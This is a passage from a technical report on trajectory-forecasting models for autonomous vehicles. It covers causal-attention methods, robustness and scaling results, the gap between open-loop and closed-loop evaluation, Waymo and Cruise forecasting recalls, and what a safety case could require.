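The stricter setting more than halved the reaction to non-causal agents, but its average error was 15% higher than MTR's. On Waymo's standard test data, CRiTIC's error was 0.603 metres, about the same as MTR's 0.605. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a model with no links at all would score 100% for robustness, and they advise engineers to balance robustness against the number of links. They don't report what happens when the causal agents disappear, so it is unclear whether the model still responds properly to the cyclist under the stricter setting.

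CRiTIC's links scored 0.37 against the human labels, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.13, the average share of agents that are causal. The links therefore contain some information about influence. Ranking agents by distance might do as well, since causal agents tend to be closer, but the comparison doesn't include such a ranking.

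"Causal" also has a weaker meaning here than in the labelling instructions. Ahmadi and colleagues use *Granger causality*, under which one agent causes another's motion if including the first agent's past predicts that motion better than the second agent's past alone. The conditional bottleneck rewards nearly the same thing. By this definition, a car in the next lane braking for the same red light can count as a cause of the target's braking. Human labellers had to judge whether the driver would have behaved differently without that car, which a recording cannot show.

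Ahmadi and colleagues also tested whether CRiTIC generalises better to unfamiliar places, using INTERACTION, a dataset recorded at 11 locations around the world. MTR's average error rose from 0.14 metres at the training locations to 0.42 at new ones, while CRiTIC's rose from 0.19 to 0.39. They report a 29% improvement because the increase was 0.20 metres for CRiTIC and 0.28 for MTR. More than half of that difference comes from CRiTIC's higher error at the training locations. At the new locations, CRiTIC's average error was three centimetres lower than MTR's, and both models had an endpoint error of 1.07 metres.

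A hand-written rule can also guide attention. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) gives each neighbour an importance score based on its position, speed and how quickly it is approaching the target. One version multiplies the learned attention weights by these scores and rescales the products to add up to one. If the learned weights are 0.2 for a cyclist and 0.8 for a van, and the rule scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the new weights are 0.69 and 0.31. This makes the attention weights look more sensible but does not necessarily improve the forecast. Baden and colleagues found that incorrect forecasts tended to coincide with attention that departed from the rule, so such departures might serve as a warning.

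### Separating stable cues from spurious ones

Stability is another way to define a causal cue without intervening in traffic. If a cue predicts the future equally well under different conditions, it is less likely to be an accident of the training data. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2021) tests this idea on pedestrian tracks with a planted spurious cue. Models trained to rely on stable relationships gave almost the same forecasts when the strength of the cue changed, even beyond the range covered in training. Because the cue was planted, it was known to be spurious, but nobody can be equally sure about a parked van in a Waymo recording.

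Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, try to find the unstable cues automatically. Their model calculates two sets of attention weights:

causal weights = softmax(q·k / √d)

spurious weights = softmax(−q·k / √d)

If the scaled scores are 2 for the vehicle ahead and 1 for the cyclist, the causal weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the spurious weights are 0.27 and 0.73. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the second step as inverting the mask. When two neighbours have equal scores, the two sets of weights are identical and the method doesn't separate them.

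During training, the model replaces the spurious features with random variants, drawn from the variation it finds within each batch of training examples. The loss then includes a penalty if the choice of variant affects the model's performance:

L_total = L + λ Var_i(L_i)

L is the forecasting loss with the causal features alone, L_i is the loss with the i-th variant of the spurious features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. After training, the model uses only the causal features. CaDeT therefore changes both the attention and the model's sensitivity to its inputs, as CRiTIC does.

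Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call these replacements interventions, although the replacements change numbers inside the network, not the traffic itself. Intervening in the traffic would mean removing the van and observing what the driver does. The researchers chose internal changes because edited scenes can be unrealistic. However, their method uses the model's own attention to identify spurious features, so if the van wrongly gets a high attention weight, it ends up mainly among the causal features, where the penalty hardly affects it.

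In the deletion test with the Waymo car as the target, removing the non-causal agents changed CaDeT's error by 10%, against 22% for MTR. CaDeT was also more accurate, with an average error of 0.253 metres against 0.339. This is a better combination of robustness and accuracy than CRiTIC achieved, but Pourkeshavarz and colleagues don't report results with the causal agents removed either.

CaDeT's other tests are harder to interpret. Its average error was 0.638 metres when it was trained on Argoverse 2 data from Miami, Pittsburgh and Austin and tested in the dataset's other cities. When it was trained and tested on all the cities, its error was higher, at 0.713 metres. Better generalisation alone can't explain a lower error in cities the model hadn't trained on. The comparison model's error rose from 0.837 to 0.897 metres in the unfamiliar cities.

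Another test in the CaDeT paper altered the agents' past tracks to mislead the forecaster. The paper reports that CaDeT's average error rose by 0.140 metres, with an average absolute change in error of 0.087 metres. These figures can't both be right for the same set of scenes, because the average absolute change can't be smaller than the change in the average. The comparison model's figures have the same problem, so the test provides little evidence about robustness.

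### More data and larger models

A model may also become more selective simply by training on more driving. In a small dataset, many late turns might happen near a parked van by chance, but such coincidences should even out as the data grow. Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on random subsets of the Waymo data, using three subsets of each size below 100%:

| Share of training data | Average error, metres | Change in error, non-causal agents deleted |
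|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 28.0% |
| 80% | 0.901 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 25.1% |

Increasing the training data from 10% to 20% of the full set made the model more accurate but no less sensitive to non-causal agents. Most of the drop in sensitivity came between 20% and 50%. Going from 50% to 100% reduced sensitivity by another three points, about as much as deleting stationary neighbours did without new data. More data also can't remove a misleading pattern that holds throughout the recordings.

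Waymo has since trained on far more driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours, nearly 800 times as much as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains. They trained 84 transformers with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters to forecast eight agents jointly. As the training computation C increased, the lowest achievable loss followed the curve

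L(C) = aC^b + L_∞

The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards a floor, L_∞. To make the best use of extra computation, model size should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the number of training examples. The error of the closest candidate also fell with scale.

The study did not measure whether larger models use context more selectively, and it contains no test that deletes or alters neighbours. A larger model could reduce its loss by responding better to the cyclist or by extrapolating the target's own motion more accurately, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

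In the closest thing to a robustness test, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on other road users' tracks, then had them forecast the Waymo car. The models did reasonably well, and ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own. However, all the data came from Waymo's fleet, and the test did not remove neighbouring road users from the models' input.

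A deletion test on these models would be especially informative because they encode the whole scene in one coordinate frame centred on the Waymo car. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that a shared frame made Scene Transformer sensitive to distant, irrelevant agents. Testing models of different sizes would show whether scale reduces that sensitivity.

### Keeping forecasts on the lanes

LAMP, the version of MTR by Han and colleagues, is selective about where the target can go rather than about its neighbours. It makes the output depend more on the lane map. Its filter starts by following the map's connections to find every lane the target can reach. For each of the 64 typical path shapes, it then measures the distance d_k from the end of the path to those lanes and calculates

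P_lane(k) = exp(−α d_k) / Σ_j exp(−α d_j)

The experiments use α = 1, which makes a path that ends on a reachable lane about 20 times as probable as one that ends three metres away. A small network learns to predict these probabilities from the scene, and the decoder receives only the 16 highest-ranked shapes.

The filter accounted for slightly more than half of LAMP's gain over MTR in feasibility, the score for respecting lanes and traffic rules. The new path shapes alone raised the score from 0.67 to 0.71, and adding the filter raised it to 0.77. But LAMP's average error on Argoverse 2 was 0.90 metres, higher than MTR's 0.84. Stricter filtering, which let only six shapes reach the decoder, lowered feasibility to 0.76 and raised the endpoint error from 1.79 to 2.30 metres.

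Han and colleagues also tried using the map to adjust the path shapes themselves. Feasibility rose to 0.79, but the average distance between candidates fell from 6.4 to 3.9 metres because most now followed the main lanes. The researchers left this change out of the final model.

The filter's training signal comes entirely from the map. If a recorded driver ended up in the oncoming lane, training would still teach the filter to rank that path low. A driver who passes the parked van and returns within six seconds is less of a problem, because the filter ranks a path only by where it ends. The decoder can also move a path away from its original shape, so a low rank makes an illegal manoeuvre harder to predict but not impossible.

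Han and colleagues argue that planners usually reject candidates that are unreachable or break traffic rules. That makes sense for the self-driving car's own path, but its planner also needs warning when another driver may break the rules. The feasibility score, like the off-road measures, counts a forecast of such behaviour as a fault even when it is correct. The published averages also do not show how often LAMP misses drivers who leave their lanes.

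The same problem can occur with a law-abiding driver if the map leaves out the side road, because the filter will rank right turns low even after the approaching car has started to turn.

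## From forecast error to unsafe driving

How much a wrong forecast matters depends on what the self-driving car does with it. If the forecaster misses an approaching car's right turn, the self-driving car waits a few seconds longer than necessary. If the forecaster wrongly predicts a turn, the self-driving car may pull out in front of a car that is going straight.

### Three metres and one metre

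Suppose the approaching car goes straight on, and the forecast for three seconds ahead puts it three metres too far along the main road. Waymo's benchmark would count this candidate as wrong, because at that speed it allows an error of only 1.90 metres along the direction of travel. But the self-driving car waits either way, so the error does no harm.

Suppose the self-driving car edges forward for a better view and plans to stop with 0.8 metres between its front and the cyclist's predicted path. The cyclist slows down, passes after five seconds and rides one metre closer to the side road than predicted, which is enough for a collision. The benchmark still counts this forecast as correct because its limit for sideways error at five seconds is 1.71 metres.

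Accuracy is therefore only one of four properties to check:

| Property | Meaning at the junction | How a system can have it and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The forecast path is close to the real one | A small error falls exactly where the self-driving car wants to go |
| Robustness | Irrelevant changes, such as moving the parked van, barely alter the forecast | The model ignores the cyclist as well |
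| Calibration | Of all cars given a 30% chance of turning, 30% turn | The model gives every car 30%, whatever the car is doing |
| Safety | The self-driving car does not put others at unreasonable risk | – |

Safety is a property of the whole vehicle and the roads it uses, so a forecaster can't be safe on its own. Hagenus and colleagues distinguish natural robustness, which concerns changes that could occur in normal driving, from adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes designed to do the most damage. A model may be robust to one kind of change but not the other.

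### What a planner does with a forecast

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, write planning as an optimisation problem. The planner chooses controls u_k, such as steering and acceleration, that minimise

Σ_k J_k(z_k, u_k) + J_N(z_N), subject to z_{k+1} = f(z_k, u_k)

Here z_k is the self-driving car's state at step k, f describes how the car moves, and the terms J penalise things like slow progress and jerky driving. Forecasts add constraints that rule out positions too close to where other agents are predicted to be, so a wrong forecast can rule out a safe path or allow a dangerous one.

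Many planners use only the most probable candidate for each agent. This is risky because, as the earlier training example showed, that candidate may not belong to the most likely manoeuvre. A *contingency planner* instead prepares one plan for the approaching car turning right and another for it going straight on. The two plans must be identical for the first moments, so that the self-driving car's actions suit both cases until the other driver's intention becomes clearer.

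*Driving is a Game* points out that successful planners mostly use forecasts to discard unsafe paths from the many they generate for their own car. SPDM, the planner the paper builds on, assumes that all other road users keep a constant velocity. Such simple planners handle routine traffic almost perfectly, but they struggle with merges and lane changes in dense traffic, where other drivers may make room. The paper adds LAformer's forecasts and a step in which the agents repeatedly adjust to one another. Together, these improved results on interactive lane changes by 11% over the best existing planners. The paper's headline comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two additions.

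### Why a recording can't settle the matter

An *open-loop* test scores forecasts or plans against recorded driving. In a *closed-loop* test, usually run in a simulator, the vehicle acts on its forecasts and the scene continues from its new position.

Suppose a recording shows a self-driving car waiting while an approaching driver goes past without braking. With a new forecaster, the self-driving car would have edged out. The other driver might then have braked or swerved, but the recording contains neither response. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the *dynamics gap*. Changing the forecaster changes how the self-driving car drives and therefore how others drive, so the futures that the forecaster should have predicted also change.

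The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a car following its own plans reaches positions the recorded driver never reached. If it drifts half a metre out of its lane, it has to plan its next move from there. Open-loop scores also tend to penalise good alternatives, such as waiting when the recorded driver drove on. Closed-loop scores are also imperfect because they depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a path into steering and braking.

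Some serious faults barely affect a model's score on recorded driving. *PLOP* (2020) gives the example of a model that ignores traffic lights. An offline benchmark would penalise it only in the few frames where the car should begin to brake. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, tested two planners in a simulator and found that they earned almost the same overall driving score. One got further by driving more aggressively, while the other broke fewer rules. Replaying a recording can't show this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

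### Does a better forecast produce better driving?

Tran and colleagues tested eight forecasters with two planners in a simulator, running 50 scenarios for each forecaster in each experiment. Their driving score averages safety, speed and comfort, with safety measured by how often the car came within a metre of another road user. All the learned forecasters were trained on data from the same simulator, so unfamiliar data can't explain the results.

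Tran and colleagues found no significant relationship between average error on recorded data and driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, DESPOT, larger errors went with better driving, though they reject that as a real effect. When they measured error during the simulated drives instead, lower error clearly went with better driving. They attribute 77.0% of the mismatch to the dynamics gap with the simpler planner and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages aren't shares of a whole, because the effects they list for separate factors add up to more than the total mismatch.

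Speed mattered too. DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, so a slow forecaster leaves it less time to plan. Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation to give it more:

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | With 10 times as long | With 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
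| Recurrent network, no context | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |

The two models that use maps and neighbours led to worse driving than constant-velocity prediction, even with thirty times as long to plan. Context may still help on real roads, because the simulated road users follow a motion model, which simple rules may predict better than they predict people.

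Bouzidi and colleagues used real recordings from nuPlan, a planning benchmark, and more recent transformers. They picked 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which the self-driving car and another agent would have reached the same point within three seconds of each other. They then paired each forecaster with a planner that uses only the top candidate and with a contingency planner. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the endpoint errors come from separate open-loop tests:

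| Forecaster | Endpoint error, metres | Top-candidate planner: collisions | Score | Contingency planner: collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.07 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, reduced | 1.15 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| AutoBots | 1.27 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| MTR | 1.31 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR, reduced | 1.40 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
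| Simple motion rules | 2.60–5.37 | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

Even when given the exact future movements of all other road users, the top-candidate planner collided in six of the 50 scenes and the contingency planner in one. Switching to the contingency planner reduced collisions for every forecaster in the table, but lower endpoint error did not consistently reduce them.

Bouzidi and colleagues emphasise that the reduced MTR, with 86% fewer parameters, drove at least as well as the full model. I would not rely much on its collision rate, because 8% against 2% is four scenes against one, and the order reverses with the other planner. The results for the simple motion rules are more informative. With the contingency planner, these rules scored lower than every learned model, so context probably does help the car drive well if the planner can use several candidates. However, the other road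 users replayed their recorded paths and could not react to the self-driving car.

The two studies differ on how much it matters if forecasts change from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between these changes and driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the top-candidate planner did worst with AutoBots, whose forecasts changed the most among the full-size models. A planner that follows only the top-ranked candidate has to start again whenever another candidate replaces it. The contingency planner seemed less sensitive to these changes.

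In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) compared average error with driving performance over 9,059 scenarios and again found only a weak relationship. They propose giving more weight to the spread of the candidate paths when a scene looks critical and to accuracy when it looks simple. This fits the junction, where a planner needs warning of both the turn and the straight path. But they measure spread by the area the candidates cover, so a model could raise it by scattering paths over the pavement.

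Evidence about planners' own paths supports the same conclusion. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for complete driving systems. Across seven of them, distance from the recorded path correlated only weakly with closed-loop driving performance (a rank correlation of −0.36, not statistically significant). Across eight systems, a score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. However, a high closed-loop score is not the same as safety. SafeDrive had the best collision record and ranked third on the score that includes collisions, but it ranked fifth in closed-loop driving, partly because the simulator penalises driving too slowly.

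*Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* lists scores in nuPlan's open-loop test of 42 out of 100 for the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and 86 for a related planner, PDM-Open. Yet *Driving is a Game* describes planners like PDM-Closed as dominating the standard planning benchmarks.

### When lower error does help

In Waymo's scaling study, by contrast, open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell together as training computation grew. For the closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues gave their joint forecasters a route to follow and let them drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other agents replayed recordings, and others were learned models that could react.

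The explanation is convincing. Other studies compare models that differ in architecture, size and training objective, any of which can affect driving, whereas this study varied only the scale of one design. An engineer improving a single model can therefore have some confidence that lower error will mean better driving. The same confidence isn't justified when choosing between MTR and Wayformer by their leaderboard scores.

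The definition of failure also makes the forecasting and driving results more likely to agree. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Since the models learned to imitate recorded drivers, a better imitator should do well on both the forecasting and driving tests.

A driving system can also perform badly even when its forecaster is good. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) connected MTR to a controller and tested it in the CARLA simulator. The car completed 89.8% of its routes on average, but its driving score was only 20.4 out of 100. A rule-based planner with access to the simulator's true state scored 72.0. They attribute MTR's low score to the controller, which didn't encode all the traffic rules.

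### Two recalls that name wrong predictions

Simulations show how a forecast could cause a crash, and two filings with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describe real crashes caused by forecasts.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turning lane. It was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane made contact with the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car made contact with the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

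The filing describes the defect as a possible wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion, and NHTSA (2024) describes it similarly. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo had updated all of them by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the report.

Throughout the tow, the pickup pointed in one direction and moved in another. Its motion made sense only in relation to the tow truck. It isn't clear from the filing whether the software linked the two vehicles or what kind of model made the forecast, so the case can't be attributed to a transformer's use of context.

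The Cruise case is closer to this report's subject. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car. The software first detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), when the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

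In effect, the forecast relied more on an assumption about the front section, which the car could no longer see, than on the braking of the rear section directly ahead. The rear section was the target, and the front section was context that should have lost its influence once it was out of sight. The fault came with a software release on 12 January 2023, and Cruise replaced that software two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 systems, and NHTSA (2023) noted that the problem could also affect forecasts for tractor trailers.

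These two cases don't show how often wrong forecasts cause crashes. In some recalls of driverless cars, the stated defect is something other than forecasting. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) concerns what Cruise's software did after a collision. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

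### From unstable context to unreliable cars

Retraining Q-EANet changed which neighbouring road users helped its forecasts but barely changed its average error. One can argue from findings like this that driverless cars are less dependable than their test scores suggest. Companies retrain their models regularly, and if each new version reacts to different neighbours, an update could make a car worse at junctions without affecting its benchmark score. The problem could then go unnoticed until the car misjudged a cyclist on the road.

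The Cruise recall shows that part of this is realistic, since a routine release introduced a forecasting fault. But the filing doesn't attribute that fault to retraining, and one such case isn't enough to support the argument.

Its weakest assumption is that the systems on the road resemble the published models. They may have something in common, since Waymo's researchers developed Wayformer and MotionLM, and Baniodeh and colleagues build directly on both. But Baniodeh and colleagues' training set is far larger than the public ones, and more data made at least one published model less sensitive to irrelevant neighbours. Nobody outside the companies can say whether that trend continues at the companies' scale.

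A changed forecast often won't change how the car drives, although the argument also assumes that it will. In Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations, the contingency planner's performance held up until the average forecast error reached about 1.3 metres. But an average can obscure a single scene in which the car's behaviour depended on the forecast for a cyclist. The published evidence justifies testing deployed systems for this weakness, but it doesn't show that they have it.

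### What companies disclose

Baniodeh and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of Waymo's research models. The models use five seconds of history to forecast eleven seconds ahead, and they learned only from miles driven by human safety drivers. Their inputs are limited to the kinds of information in the public dataset. The researchers argue that their results could apply to onboard systems because the best models are fairly small, about a fiftieth of the size of a language model trained with the same computation. The report doesn't identify the model that drives Waymo's taxis.

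Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defines the affected vehicles by the date of their map as well as their software. This confirms that the driverless cars used a map that Waymo maintained and updated, so tests with faulty maps are relevant to real vehicles.

The move towards end-to-end systems makes outside checks harder. Waymo's combined decoder still produces a forecast that testers can inspect. When a system produces a path directly from camera images, testers can only observe how the car's own plan changes, and removing a cyclist means editing video instead of deleting a track. Bouzidi and colleagues note that separate modules remain popular partly because engineers find them easier to interpret and validate.

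### What a safety case could ask for

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Low average error would be a small part of the safety case for a forecaster.

A safety evaluation should include closed-loop deletion tests that both remove road users and put them back. Removing the parked van should barely change the drive, but removing the cyclist or putting the cyclist back should change it. The evaluation should also include the paired tests with bent roads and faulty maps.

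Road users can also be missing from a forecaster's input because the detector failed to find them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) moved the points in laser scans by less than two centimetres, which is within the sensors' normal inaccuracy. This changed the number of obstacles that the detectors found by up to 17.5%. The forecasters they tested coped with most of these disturbances, but some small ones caused large deviations. A test that starts from perfect tracks would miss this. Hagenus and colleagues list related checks, such as removing part of an agent's history to imitate late detection, and warn that training on disturbed data often makes a model less accurate on clean data.

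A company could test agreement between training runs by training the same forecaster five times, connecting each version to the same planner and counting the scenes in which the self-driving car acts differently. Disagreement about a distant parked car would count only if it changed how the self-driving car drove. The counted scenes would be good candidates for human review.

All these tests need many scenes to show that a system is safe. Fifty scenes are enough to reveal a bad planner, but a system that gets through all 50 without a collision could still have a true collision rate as high as 6% in such scenes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

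No set of tests will include every towed pickup, so the car also needs a way to notice while driving that its forecasts are failing. One method compares each forecast with what the agent does next. *Driving is a Game* does this for its own assumptions about interaction. Suppose the planner expects the approaching car to yield, while LAformer's original forecast has it driving on. The planner starts with a confidence of 0.5 in its own version. If the car's next position is four times as likely under LAformer's forecast, Bayes' rule gives

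0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

A second observation like the first reduces the confidence to about 0.06. The planner then relies mainly on LAformer's forecast and drives more cautiously.

A similar check might have caught the error with the towed pickup, which stayed at an odd angle. It would have had less time to catch the error with the bus, which braked within a few seconds of its front section disappearing from view. The check also can't help if LAformer is wrong too, because the planner falls back on the forecaster it started with.

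A fallback has to work when the forecaster is wrong. Behind the bus, a separate braking system could have used only the measured distance to the rear section and the closing speed. At 10 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, so the system must act no later than that distance if the way ahead is blocked. Such a system still makes assumptions about the future, but assuming that the gap will keep closing at the same rate doesn't depend on lanes, neighbours or training data. If the self-driving car has already edged into the cyclist's path, however, stopping there may be the worst choice.

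Two international standards guide this work. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance falls short, as with the pickup. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk in known scenarios, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to AI components, including their requirements, training data, testing and monitoring in use. Both standards specify a process but no maximum forecast error, and manufacturers have to justify their own choice of tests.
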